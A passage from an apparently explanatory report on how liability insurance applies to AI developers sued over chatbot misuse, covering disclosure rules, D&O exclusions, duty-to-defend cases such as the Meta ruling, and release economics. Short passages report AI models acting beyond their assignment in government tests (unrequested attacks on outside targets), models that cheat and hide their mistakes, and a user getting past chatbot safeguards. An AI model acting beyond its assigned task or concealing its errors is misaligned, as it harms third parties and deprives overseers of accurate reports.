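The testers' report is a bigger problem if Marlow left it out of its insurance application. California law requires an applicant to disclose facts it knows to be material, unless the insurer can find them out for itself. A fact is material if it would probably have affected whether the insurer sold the policy or what it charged. The insurer can rescind the policy even if the applicant left the fact out by accident, so it would not have to prove that Marlow intended to deceive or harm anyone.

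The interviewer in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* says insurers now ask AI companies for evaluation results and model cards, which describe what a model can do and how it performed in tests. David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, warns in the interview that an answer in an application can become a strict warranty, meaning the company may lose its cover if the answer proves untrue. He advises companies to negotiate terms under which only knowing and material misstatements affect cover, only the people responsible lose it, and the insurer cannot rescind the whole policy.

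He also suggests having risk managers certify only what they themselves know. This would help Marlow if the testers had never told its risk manager about the flaw, but not if the manager had read their report and answered "none" to a question about known safety problems. A report written in June also cannot make an honest answer given in January false, unless the policy required Marlow to keep its answers up to date.

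### Directors who have seen a warning

Directors-and-officers policies usually give the insured more protection against accusations of wrongdoing. The common American conduct exclusions remove cover for deliberate fraud, deliberate crimes and illegal personal profit, but only after a final court judgment that nobody can appeal. Until then, the insurer must generally keep paying for the defence. A settlement usually prevents such a judgment, which is why RSUI could not use the fraud exclusion against Dole's chief executive. Policies also commonly prevent an insurer from using one director's fraud to deny cover to another.

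An allegation that managers knew about a problem therefore does not trigger the exclusion. In April 2026, investors sued the online lender Upstart, alleging its management had known its AI lending model was badly calibrated. National Law Review's *The Evolving Contours of Artificial Intelligence as a D&O Exposure* (2026) says policies may cover the defence of such suits and possibly the liability.

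President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026. In a social media post the following month, David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House task force on AI, said that an insurer could in some circumstances use a safety issue reported internally under the accord to deny directors-and-officers coverage, according to Hindustan Times. He thought this would give the accord some force. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that internal teams and outside auditors are supposed to report to an independent committee of each company's board, which should make sure that problems are fixed. The accord does not specify what the committee must do about a serious finding.

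The usual conduct exclusions do not support Sacks. A report to a board committee is not a final judgment, and a director who ignores it has not necessarily committed fraud or a crime.

His argument is stronger when a company applies for a new policy or a higher limit. Insurers often ask applicants to state that they know of nothing likely to lead to a claim, and then exclude claims arising from anything they should have disclosed. A committee member who had read that Marlow's chatbot could attack hospitals could not safely sign that statement. She would do better to report the problem to the current insurer, because many policies treat a later claim as if it were made in the year the insured reported the circumstances.

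A director may also need the insurance more after reading the warning. Under Delaware law, directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings can owe damages to their own company for acting in bad faith, and the company generally cannot pay those damages. They would need "Side A" cover, which pays for directors' losses when the company cannot. National Law Review's *Nvidia's Insurance Blind Spot* distinguishes this from Side B, which reimburses the company when it pays its directors' losses, and Side C, which covers the company itself in suits by investors. Reports to the committee would make it easier for shareholders to show what the directors knew, but the insurer might still have to pay a settlement.

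### A published failure rate

Suppose Marlow publishes a safety report on launch day, disclosing its testers' finding that the chatbot's safeguards failed in 20% of tests involving hospital equipment. After Reed's attack, the family's lawyers would quote that figure early in their complaint.

But 20% is the chance that one attempt produces working code, not the chance that somebody dies. Suppose ten users a year want to attack a hospital, each tries ten times, and each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success. Each user then has about an 89% chance of getting working code. If one in 20 of those who get it breaks into a hospital's network and kills a patient, the chance of at least one death in a year is about 37%. That is a grave risk to take knowingly, but a death is not "highly probable", so Marlow would probably keep its cover for compensation in California.

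With 100 such users, the chance of a death rises to about 99%, although the failure rate in the safety report is still 20%. The insurer could then argue that Marlow knew a death was substantially certain, and Marlow would reply that it did not know who would die or where. The insurer would also have to show that the executives had some idea how many people would try, because the test in California is what they actually knew.

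The table shows how the rest of the tests would probably come out for Marlow with ten would-be attackers a year.

| Test | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 533 | The insurer can pay compensation but not punitive damages | Emails showing that the executives thought a death was highly probable |
| Expected-or-intended exclusion, California | Marlow keeps its cover | The same emails |
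| Expected-or-intended exclusion, where courts ask what the insured should have expected | Uncertain | An earlier attack through the same flaw would probably end the cover |
| British "deliberate acts" exclusion | Marlow keeps its cover | Proof that somebody in charge wanted to injure patients |
| British reasonable-precautions condition | Uncertain | A serious attempt to fix the flaw before launch would help Marlow |
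| Known-injury clause | Marlow keeps its cover | Patients already injured when the policy began, whose injuries continued |
| Insurance application | Marlow keeps its cover if its answers were true | A false answer about safety problems that Marlow already knew about |
| Directors' conduct exclusion | Does not apply to the shareholders' suit | A final judgment that a director deliberately deceived shareholders |

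Publishing the report could help Marlow at its next renewal, because an insurer would find it hard to claim that Marlow had concealed a test result anybody could read online. But publication would not correct a false answer Marlow had given earlier, and its insurer might respond at renewal by raising the price or adding an AI exclusion.

### What developers now put in writing

Real developers publish similar warnings. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it two days later. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests. The UK's AI Security Institute then tested an earlier version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated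 runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Insurance Business' *OpenAI admits its AI models have learned to cheat* (2026) treated another disclosure, about models that hide their own mistakes, as a question of who would pay for the consequences.

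These statements show that the companies know what their models could do without safeguards, but not that they expect a user of the public version to kill somebody. The 29.2% figure is particularly easy to misread because it describes what a model did unprompted with its filters off, not how often a criminal could get past those filters. Marlow's 20% would be more damaging because it measures how often the safeguards failed in the product on sale. A sincere finding that a model fell below a danger threshold would help the developer even if the finding was wrong, because the mistake would look more like negligence than recklessness.

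The warning about misuse in Anthropic's prospectus is even weaker evidence, because the company also lists war and natural disasters as possible insurance gaps (National Law Review, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

### Whether candid testing costs a developer its cover

A lawyer who cared only about the insurance might advise Marlow to test less, or to discuss the results by telephone. Lawyers have given similar advice in cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which drew on interviews with people who respond to data breaches, found that lawyers often told investigators not to write reports, for fear that plaintiffs would obtain them. This made it harder for the companies to learn how to prevent another breach. The research concerned investigations after an attack, not tests before a launch, but the lawyers' motive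 would be the same.

But a developer that avoids testing can also lose cover. If an insurer asks Marlow for evaluation results and Marlow has none, the insurer may refuse to sell it a policy. Britain's Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to disclose what a reasonable search would have revealed, so not having looked is no excuse. Courts that ask what an insured developer should have expected may hold against it a flaw it never tested for. A jury might also see a decision not to test as conscious disregard of other people's safety and award punitive damages, which Marlow would have to pay itself in California. The largest developers have less choice about testing, because a California law passed in 2025 requires them to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks.

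The incentive to avoid testing is strongest in California, because section 533 and the expected-or-intended exclusion both depend on what the insured actually knew there. A developer that never tested its chatbot has a better claim to coverage for compensation than one that found a serious flaw and launched without fixing it. But testing also lets a developer fix the flaws it finds. If Marlow cut the failure rate from 20% to 1% before launch, the chance of a death in the example would fall from 37% to about 5% a year, and the safety report would be good evidence that Marlow did not expect Reed's attack.

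## Who pays to defend claims that may be unfounded

Suppose Marlow's testers had found nothing wrong and its executives had received no warning. The family of Reed's victim would not know that, and might still allege that Marlow knew its chatbot could attack patient monitors and launched it anyway. Two years later, a jury decides that Marlow did not know and was not careless. Marlow owes the family nothing but has spent $5 million on lawyers and experts.

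Marlow usually can't recover that money from the family, because in the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. English courts usually make the loser pay most of the winner's costs, but people who bring injury claims have been largely exempt since 2013. So Marlow would probably be little better off in England.

That leaves the insurer, which decides whether to defend Marlow mainly by reading the complaint. The insurer can therefore refuse to defend an innocent company that is falsely accused of deliberate wrongdoing. How often this happens depends on how generously courts read complaints.

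### The broad duty in California

California's courts have traditionally read insurers' promises to defend policyholders very generously. *Gray v. Zurich Insurance Co.* (1966) arose after a motorist named Jones sued Dr Vernon Gray for assault, alleging that Gray had attacked him wilfully and maliciously. Gray said he had hit Jones in self-defence after Jones approached his car menacingly and pulled open the door. Zurich refused to defend Gray because his policy excluded injuries he caused intentionally. Gray paid for his own defence and lost, and the jury awarded Jones $6,000.

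The California Supreme Court held that Zurich should have defended Gray. An insurer must defend any suit that could lead to a covered judgment, even if the complaint describes only a deliberate act. Jones might have won damages for something less than a deliberate attack, for example if Gray had been defending himself but had carelessly used too much force. Zurich also argued that section 533, the state's ban on insuring wilful acts, prevented it from defending Gray. The court disagreed, because paying a lawyer to answer an accusation does not encourage anyone to commit the wrong. Zurich had to pay Gray's legal costs and the $6,000.

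Under that rule, Marlow would have a strong claim to a defence. The family alleges that Marlow knew of the danger, but a jury could reject that allegation and still find, on much the same facts, that Marlow had tested its chatbot carelessly.

An insurer can owe a defence even when the law forbids it to pay the damages. The policy in *Downey Venture v. LMI Insurance Co.* (1998) expressly covered malicious prosecution, which means bringing a baseless lawsuit out of malice. A California appeal court held that section 533 barred the insurer from paying damages for malicious prosecution, because it is always deliberate, but that the insurer still had to defend the claim. Because the policy expressly promised this cover, the customer could reasonably expect to get something for its premium. The customer would have had a weaker argument if the policy had not mentioned malicious prosecution.

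Insurers can sometimes recover the cost of defending claims that their policies could not have covered. In *Buss v. Superior Court* (1997), a business partner had sued Jerry Buss, the owner of the Los Angeles Lakers basketball team, on 27 grounds, of which only defamation was potentially covered by his insurance. His insurer, Transamerica, spent about $1 million on his defence, and its expert estimated that the defamation claim accounted for no more than about $55,000 of that. The California Supreme Court held that an insurer must defend the whole suit if any claim in it is potentially covered, but may afterwards reclaim any costs that it can prove relate only to claims that are not.

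Marlow would probably have to repay less than Buss, who faced claims over a range of business dealings. Every claim against Marlow concerns the same death, so an expert who studies the chatbot's replies to Reed helps answer all of them. The insurer may also have to keep paying for longer than it expects. In April 2026 a federal court in California upheld an insurer's duty to defend a property company even after the covered claim had been dismissed, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Court Upholds Insurer’s Duty to Defend After Covered Claim Is Dismissed* (2026).

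Under a later California decision, an insurer that never owed a defence can recover everything it spent on one, provided it reserved the right to do so. The highest courts of Illinois and Pennsylvania have refused to allow this unless the policy provides for it. In both cases, a city or a civil-rights group had sued gun sellers over crimes committed with guns, so a developer facing a misuse suit has a useful precedent in those states.

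An insurer that reserves the right to argue that Marlow acted wilfully also has a conflict of interest, because it would benefit if the trial showed that. California law then lets the customer choose its own lawyer at the insurer's expense, but only at the rates the insurer normally pays for similar work. If the insurer normally pays $400 an hour and Marlow's lawyer charges $1,200, Marlow pays two-thirds of the bill even though its insurance covers its defence.

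### How Meta lost its defence

The Delaware Superior Court applied California law much less generously in *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faces about 3,400 complaints on behalf of children who used its platforms, about 1,700 from school districts and local governments, and lawsuits from 43 states. The plaintiffs allege that Meta designed its platforms to exploit children's psychological weaknesses and keep them engaged, and that this led to addiction, depression and self-harm. The schools and states want to recover what they spent on the resulting mental health crisis.

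Meta asked its general liability insurers to pay for its defence. Hartford companies had insured Facebook from 2004 to 2007 and Instagram from 2011 to 2012. Chubb companies had sold Facebook primary, umbrella and excess policies between 2007 and 2016, and Meta umbrella policies from 2020 to 2023. The insurers largely refused, although they agreed to defend some of the children's suits while reserving the right to deny coverage later. In November 2024 Hartford asked the court in Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, to rule that it owed no defence. Chubb asked for the same ruling and brought in Meta's other insurers, at least 17 of which remained in the case.

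Meta first asked the judge, Sheldon Rennie, to wait. Under California law, a court must postpone an insurance dispute if it depends on facts that the injury case will decide, so that a company does not have to fight its insurers and the plaintiffs at the same time. Rennie refused, saying that he would only compare the complaints with the policies and would not decide what Meta had actually intended.

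On 27 February 2026 he ruled for the insurers. The policies covered injuries caused by an accident, and he used a two-step test to decide whether the plaintiffs alleged one. He first asked whether they accused Meta of anything other than strictly deliberate conduct. If they did not, he would ask whether they described some additional, unexpected and independent event that caused the harm.

Meta failed the first step because it had chosen how to design its platforms. Many plaintiffs accused it of negligence, but Rennie held that the label didn't matter if they alleged deliberate acts, and neither did whether Meta had meant to hurt anybody. He cited a California case about a woman who hired contractors to cut down trees on land she wrongly believed was hers. The contractors cut the trees she told them to cut, so there was no accident. There might have been one if a contractor had dropped a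 chainsaw, but nobody accused Meta of a comparable mishap.

For both steps he relied heavily on *AIU Insurance Co. v. McKesson Corp.*, a 2024 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Local governments had accused McKesson, an opioid distributor, of flooding the market. McKesson argued that doctors, pharmacists and users had caused the addictions more directly. The Ninth Circuit called their actions "functionally inevitable and entirely foreseeable results" of McKesson's own conduct and held that its insurers had no duty to defend it. The court did not publish the decision as precedent, so it was persuasive but not binding.

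Rennie thought Meta's case was similar. Meta had argued that users, not Meta, created the harmful posts, and that these posts were an unforeseen event like the sexual abuse in Ledesma. In that case, the California Supreme Court held that a builder could be insured for negligently hiring an abuser. Rennie replied that Meta had allegedly built its platforms to deliver other people's posts and hold children's attention, so harmful posts were a predictable result.

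Meta also argued that the plaintiffs might amend their complaints to describe an accident. Rennie held that this was speculation. He accepted that the California Supreme Court had considered a possible amendment in Gray, but said that Jones could have changed his legal theory without alleging new facts, whereas the plaintiffs suing Meta would need new ones.

### What has happened since

On 25 March 2026, less than a month after Rennie's ruling, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent. The plaintiff, a woman of 20 who traced her social media addiction back to childhood, won $6 million, according to the Financial Express article *Legal blow to Meta as US court backs youth addiction claims*. Meta asked Rennie to reconsider, arguing that the verdict proved a jury could regard its conduct as accidental.

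The Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026) states that a company can be liable for negligence without having caused an "accident" in the insurance sense. It adds that the insurers' duty to defend Meta depended on the complaints and on what the insurers knew when Meta first asked for a defence, so evidence from a later trial was irrelevant. By that reasoning, even a verdict that cleared Meta completely would not have helped it recover its legal costs.

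Meta appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on 11 June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026) reported that the wave of lawsuits could cost social media companies as much as $400 billion. No decision on the appeal had been reported by early December. Chubb's claim to recover the defence costs it had already paid is on hold until the appeal is decided.

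Formally, Rennie decided only who pays for the defence. The insurers had not yet asked him to rule on damages, which they conceded might require evidence. But that limit is unlikely to help Meta much. Because the duty to defend is broader than the duty to indemnify, California courts generally hold that an insurer that owes no defence owes no indemnity either.

The stakes for Meta have since grown. State attorneys general resolved their federal case against the company on 26 August, and *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) gives the headline figure as $17.1 billion.

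Google may get a different result from Meta because it sued before its insurers did. Meta filed about two months after Hartford, but Google sued in California some weeks before subsidiaries of the insurer AIG asked a Delaware court to declare that they did not have to pay for Google's defence in the social media suits. In September the Delaware judge put the insurers' case on hold and told the parties to litigate in California (Atkins (2026), in *Google MDL Coverage Suit Belongs In Calif., Del. Judge Rules*).

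### The argument over the Meta ruling

Lawyers who represent policyholders dislike the decision. Malone and O'Neill (2026) call it potentially troubling in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*. According to Bloomberg Law, Cléa Liquard had already called similar reasoning in SureFire, the case about a maker of gun accessories, "misguided and very cramped". Her firm, Covington & Burling, represents Meta.

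Their best argument is that almost every product results from deliberate decisions. A carmaker decides how to design its brakes, and if they fail, its customers will say the design was negligent. The California Supreme Court held in 1959 that a manufacturer's insurance could cover defective aluminium doors, although the company had meant to sell them. If harm from a deliberate design could never count as an accident, manufacturers would be insured against mistakes in assembly but not in design.

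Rennie's reading of the case law is also open to question. He wrote that harm no longer counted as an accident merely because it was unintended, relying on a 2011 appeal decision about a man who had kicked a friend in the groin. But in Ledesma (2018), the California Supreme Court defined an accident as an unexpected "happening or consequence", and a deliberate act can have unexpected consequences. Rennie acknowledged in a footnote that the cases were in tension, because courts treat a company's intent as irrelevant but then ask what its purpose was.

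The insurers answer that they sold cover for accidents, and that plaintiffs should not be able to turn a business strategy into an accident by adding the word "negligent". They also say that courts must decide coverage early, because otherwise insurers would have to pay for thousands of suits they never agreed to defend. Rennie agreed, adding that if an insurer conceded coverage merely by defending a doubtful case, insurers would refuse to defend doubtful cases.

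Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026) notes that this argument about accidents now comes up often, as more companies face suits over their products' effects on society.

Insurers have a stronger case for an early decision when the policyholder is a small company than when it is Meta. An insurer that wrongly defends Meta can reclaim the money because Meta will still have it, but a start-up may have nothing left to repay. But a start-up that wrongly loses its insurer-funded defence may go bankrupt before an appeal court can correct the mistake. It would also have to pay for the dispute with its insurer, since a California policyholder who wins such a dispute can generally recover the cost only if the insurer acted in bad faith.

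On the facts alleged against Meta, the result is easier to justify than the reasoning. The plaintiffs say that Meta designed its platforms to hold children's attention, and that the platforms did so. But the same reasoning would also deny an insurer-funded defence to a company that designed its product badly while sincerely trying to make it safe.

### Whether a user's crime makes a difference

Marlow released its chatbot deliberately, so under Rennie's first step it would probably lose unless the family also described a slip. They might say that an engineer had uploaded a version without its safety filters, or that the monitoring software had crashed on the night Reed asked for the code. Either would be close to the dropped chainsaw. A decision to launch in the mistaken belief that the chatbot was safe is closer to the case of the woman who had the wrong trees cut down.

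Marlow has a better argument at the second step. Meta allegedly wanted children to spend more time on its platforms, and addiction is an extreme version of that. Marlow did not want anyone to attack a hospital, and had trained its chatbot to refuse such requests. Reed had to get past the safeguards and break into the hospital's network to kill a patient. That looks more like the abuse in Ledesma than like an opioid user's addiction.

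The SureFire decision is the main obstacle to AI developers getting a defence from their insurers. The court refused SureFire a defence even though the immediate cause of the injuries was a gunman's attack on a school. Bloomberg Law reported that SureFire filed its appeal to the Ninth Circuit in August 2025. A ruling for SureFire would help AI developers more than a win for Meta, because SureFire's case, like claims over deliberate misuse of AI, involves a stranger's crime.

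The table shows how a court that followed Rennie's reasoning might treat different accusations against Marlow.

| What the family alleges | Would the insurer probably have to defend? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software crashed and missed Reed's questions | Yes | Nobody at Marlow chose this |
| Marlow designed the safeguards badly | Uncertain | The design was deliberate, but the attack may have been an unforeseen event |
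| Marlow made the chatbot agreeable to keep users talking, and it encouraged Reed | Probably not | Very similar to the claims against Meta |
| Executives read the testers' report and launched anyway | Probably not | A deliberate decision, and the complaint says they foresaw the danger |
| Marlow failed to warn hospitals | Uncertain | Depends on whether the court treats silence as a separate mistake |

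If the family made all five accusations in one suit, the first alone would require the insurer to defend Marlow against the whole suit under Buss.

Rennie treated the failure-to-warn claims against Meta as accusations of misleading people, which he did not consider an accident. But he noted in a footnote that failure to warn might be a distinct form of negligence, which Meta had not argued separately. The families of the Florida State University victims accuse OpenAI of failing to warn, so OpenAI's lawyers could make the argument that Meta's did not.

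A claim by the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after months of conversation with ChatGPT, would be harder for OpenAI. If the estate argues that OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable to keep users engaged, an insurer will cite the Meta ruling. OpenAI could reply that murder is much further removed from that goal than addiction is.

In the Tumbler Ridge suits, the September plaintiffs say that managers overruled staff who wanted to alert the police, so they are alleging a deliberate choice. An insurer could cite a California case, which Rennie mentions, in which an employee's failure to report her employer's sexual violence did not count as separate negligence. That case differs because the abuser was the employer, while the Tumbler Ridge killer was OpenAI's customer.

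Timing could matter too. Rennie held that insurers must consider what they know at the time the customer asks for a defence. Under an earlier case he cited, an insurer that owes no defence need not watch the lawsuit for new claims. If the family amended its complaint to mention the crashed monitoring software, Marlow would have to send the new version to its insurer and ask again. The Florida State plaintiffs have already amended their complaint once.

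### Suits by public prosecutors

California has a stricter rule for some consumer-protection suits. When the state's attorney general or a local prosecutor seeks fines, penalties or restitution under its unfair-competition and false-advertising laws, Section 533.5 of the Insurance Code forbids insurers to pay those sums or the cost of the defence. The ban applies even if the accusation is false, and insurers cannot agree to waive it.

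*Adir International v. Starr Indemnity* (2021) arose after California's attorney general accused Adir, which ran the Curacao chain of shops, of misleading its customers, who were mainly Spanish-speaking immigrants. Adir's insurer, Starr, began paying for the defence but stopped when the attorney general's office told it that section 533.5 prohibited the payments. Adir argued that the statute violated its constitutional right to hire a lawyer. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because Adir could still hire one with its own money and had no constitutional right to have an insurer pay.

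If California's attorney general accused Marlow of falsely advertising its chatbot as safe and sought penalties, Marlow would have to pay for its own defence, even if it proved every advertisement true. The accusation is easy to make against a company that publishes claims about its safety testing.

In August 2024, the San Francisco city attorney brought a comparable case against the operators of 16 websites that used AI to turn photographs of real people into nude images. He relied partly on the unfair-competition law and asked for civil penalties, so section 533.5 would probably bar an insurer from defending the operators. It would probably also bar insurers from defending Meta against California's own consumer claims, regardless of what the Delaware Supreme Court decides about accidents.

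Section 533.5 does not apply in the same way to the other government suits against AI developers. Florida is suing OpenAI, and Kentucky is suing Character Technologies, each under its own laws. British Columbia is suing in California, but it is not one of the prosecutors the section lists. The Ninth Circuit read that list narrowly in 1997, holding that the section did not stop an insurer from paying for a defence against federal prosecutors.

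Insurers would have other reasons to refuse to defend those cases. A lawyer quoted in a press report on Perkins Coie's website said that the government claims against Meta seek civil penalties, disgorgement of profits and other relief that a court might not regard as "damages". The report also says Delaware's top court ruled in 2022 that Chubb companies did not have to defend the pharmacy chain Rite Aid against Ohio counties, because the counties' economic losses were too far removed from any individual's opioid injury. Insurers could refuse to defend against British Columbia's demand for a new school for the same reason, but not against the families' claims, which are over particular deaths and injuries.

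### What a defence costs

A simple case can cost a few hundred thousand dollars to defend. After a gunman killed 12 people in a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012, the parents of one victim sued the online shops that had sold him ammunition and other equipment. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2015, before trial. Each side in a US lawsuit usually pays its own legal costs, but a Colorado law makes an exception for suits of this kind, and the judge ordered the parents to pay the sellers' costs of about $203,000.

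Engine, an American advocacy group for start-ups, estimated in 2019 that a small internet company would spend $15,000 to $80,000 asking a court to dismiss a suit over its users' posts. If the case went on to the exchange of evidence, the bill could exceed $500,000. At $500,000 each, defending the 37 Tumbler Ridge suits separately would cost OpenAI $18.5 million before any trial. OpenAI would probably save money by defending many of them together, but its lawyers are likely to be more expensive than a small company's.

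Defence costs are much higher when a company fights thousands of claims for years. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, and patients sued, alleging that the company had knowingly hidden the risk of heart attacks. Merck reported spending about $285 million on its defence in 2005 and about $500 million in 2006. It won most of the trials, then settled most of the remaining American claims for $4.85 billion.

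No AI developer faces nearly as many injury suits as Merck did, but the accusation is similar. Merck's experience shows that a company can win repeatedly and still spend hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI could afford that, but a start-up with $3 million could not cover even the $5 million that Marlow spent defending one suit.

These sums are one reason insurers fight so hard over the duty to defend. Under a standard general liability policy, defence costs do not count towards the limit, and the duty to defend ends only when the insurer has used up the limit on judgments or settlements. An insurer that sold Marlow $10 million of cover could therefore spend $30 million on lawyers and still owe up to $10 million in damages. Hartford's oldest policies for Facebook date from 2004, when Facebook was a few months old, and Hartford probably did not charge enough to cover thousands of lawsuits.

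### Other policies and exclusions

A developer that loses its general liability defence will probably look to its other policies, but they may not help. Mondaq's *Insurance Coverage For Emerging AI And Social Media Liabilities* explains that the bodily-injury exclusion in many technology errors-and-omissions policies also bars coverage for emotional distress claims. Media liability insurance sometimes covers distress more broadly but is usually limited to claims over publishing. Plaintiffs avoid Section 230, the immunity for online platforms, by suing over a product's design instead of its content, and insurers can then use the same framing to deny coverage, arguing that nobody has accused the company of publishing anything.

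Policy wording can also favour the insured company. In June 2026 a federal court in California ordered Westchester Fire, one of the Chubb companies that do not have to defend Meta, to defend the Roman Catholic Bishop of Orange in more than 200 suits over sexual abuse by clergy. Simpson Thacher's *California Federal Court Holds Umbrella Insurer Must Drop Down* (2026) reports that Westchester's umbrella policies covered mental anguish and defined an occurrence as "an accident or happening or event", which is broader than the usual definition. Mondaq's *California Court Holds Umbrella Carrier May Have Defense Obligations* adds that the policies required Westchester to defend certain claims that the bishop's primary insurance did not cover. The dispute was mainly about how the primary and umbrella policies fitted together, but a developer that could negotiate the same definition would be better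 able to counter the argument that its design choices were not accidents.

Specialist policies often count defence costs towards the limit. Suppose Marlow, an AI developer, has $10 million of such cover and faces 40 suits over attacks on hospitals. If each suit costs $250,000 to defend before trial, defence costs will use up the whole limit before Marlow has paid any family. Marlow might do better to settle early, even with families whose claims are weak, because each month of legal work leaves less money for the remaining claims.

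An AI exclusion can leave Marlow without a defence paid for by its insurer, because the standard general liability policy doesn't require the insurer to defend suits the policy doesn't cover. An AI exclusion is also harder to dispute than an exclusion for intent. Marlow can respond to an intent exclusion by arguing that a jury might find it careless. It has no similar argument against an AI exclusion, because its chatbot is clearly AI and the family will say in the first pages of its complaint that a chatbot wrote the code.

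Marlow could ask its insurer to exclude damages but still pay for the defence. That would cost the insurer less than full cover, and Downey Venture suggests that a California court would enforce the promise even if the family accused Marlow of acting wilfully. Marlow would need the promise in writing before Reed's victim died. Even then, section 533.5 would prevent the insurer from paying for the defence if California's attorney general sued for penalties under the state's consumer laws.

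## Whether uninsured defence costs change what developers release

A developer that expects to pay its own lawyers, even in cases it wins, can avoid the bills by not releasing the model. Critics of liability fear that developers will hold back models that are useful and reasonably safe. Developers' decisions would depend on how much they expect to earn and how many lawsuits they expect.

### A simple release rule

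A developer that cared only about money would release a model if

B > D + n × c

where B is the profit it expects from the release, D is the damages it expects to owe, n is the number of unfounded suits it expects, and c is the cost of defending each one. An unfounded suit is one that fails because the developer is not legally liable. "Expected" means the average over everything that might happen, so a one-in-ten chance of owing $50 million counts as $5 million. For simplicity, D includes the cost of defending suits that the developer loses.

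Suppose Marlow is now a large laboratory with $1 billion in cash, and Finch is a start-up with $3 million. Finch develops open-weight models, which means it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download and run. It earns a little money by helping businesses install its models. It cannot see what users do with the models or take back the copies. The figures in the table are invented.

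| | Marlow | Finch |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit (B) | $200 million | $4 million |
| Expected damages (D) | $20 million | $1 million |
| Expected number of unfounded suits (n) | 10 | 0.8 |
| Cost of defending each suit (c) | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected cost of unfounded suits (n × c) | $50 million | $4 million |
| Expected gain, ignoring unfounded suits | $180 million | $3 million |
| Expected gain, including them | $130 million | A loss of $1 million |

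Unfounded suits cost Marlow a quarter of its expected profit, but it still releases its model. Finch would release its model if it had to pay only for harm it was liable for, but the unfounded suits make it expect to lose money on the release. The suits affect Finch more because it is smaller, and a lawsuit over a death costs about as much to defend whatever the defendant's size.

The result also depends on how quickly courts dismiss unfounded suits. Engine estimates that seeking an early dismissal costs a small internet company up to $80,000. If Finch could end each suit for that amount, its expected defence costs would fall from $4 million to $64,000 and it would release the model. But Section 230, which often lets internet companies win early, may not protect AI developers.

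### What insurance would change

An insurer has to charge more than the average claim to cover its own expenses and profit, and the extra amount is called the loading. If Finch's expected defence costs are $4 million and the loading is 30%, the premium is $5.2 million, which makes the release even less attractive. Insurance therefore can't usually make a release profitable if it loses money on average. It might do so if the insurer gets a much better price from law firms than Finch could, because the saving might exceed the loading.

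Insurance is more useful when a lawsuit is unlikely but would be ruinous. Suppose Finch has only a one-in-five chance of facing an unfounded suit, so its expected defence costs are $1 million. Under the release rule, Finch should now go ahead, because $4 million is more than $2 million. But a suit would cost $5 million, and Finch has only $3 million in cash. If its founders couldn't raise the other $2 million, they would lose a company they think is worth $20 million. A one-in-five chance of that is an expected loss of $4 million, which is more than the $3 million they would make from the release after paying damages.

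With the same 30% loading, defence cover would cost Finch $1.3 million. This is more than the average legal bill but much less than the $4 million the founders expect to lose without cover, so they would buy it and release the model. Investors might lend Finch the $2 million instead, but they would find it hard to tell whether the suit was unfounded, and few want their money spent on legal fees.

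Marlow needs insurance much less. It would pay $65 million to insure against defence costs that average $50 million, and it could pay for all ten suits from its cash. It might still buy insurance if its managers were cautious, or if they feared 200 suits instead of ten. The gaps in cover described earlier are therefore most likely to change the decisions of small companies and unusually cautious large ones.

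A very small developer may not be cautious. If Finch were worth only $100,000, a one-in-five chance of losing the company would cost the founders $20,000 on average, however large the legal bill or the judgment. They could release a dangerous model and let the company go bankrupt if anyone sued. Insurance matters most to a company that is too small to pay for a lawsuit but valuable enough that its owners want to keep it.

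### Litigation costs and useful products

Economists have long argued that legal costs can keep useful products off the market. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a widget that costs $10 to make and causes $1 of harm on average. It is worth buying for anyone who values it at more than $11. But if the manufacturer and the customer each spend 40 cents per widget on litigation, the manufacturer has to charge $11.40, and the customer's total cost is $11.80. Someone who values the widget at $11.50 will not buy it, although without the litigation she would have gained 50 cents by buying it. In an extreme case, so few people buy the product that the manufacturer withdraws it.

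The part of the price that pays for harm discourages people from buying dangerous products and rewards manufacturers for making them safer. The cost of defending unfounded suits does neither. If people will sue Finch however carefully it tests its model, it can reduce its defence costs only by releasing less.

Polinsky and Shavell estimate that the two sides in a lawsuit together spend more than a dollar on lawyers and other expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim. Beech, a light aircraft manufacturer, spent $18 million between 1971 and 1976 on insuring against claims and defending them, of which claimants received about $3 million. American sales of new light aircraft fell from 17,811 in 1978 to 1,143 in 1988. The manufacturers blamed liability for raising their prices, although they also suffered from a deep recession and high interest rates in the early 1980s.

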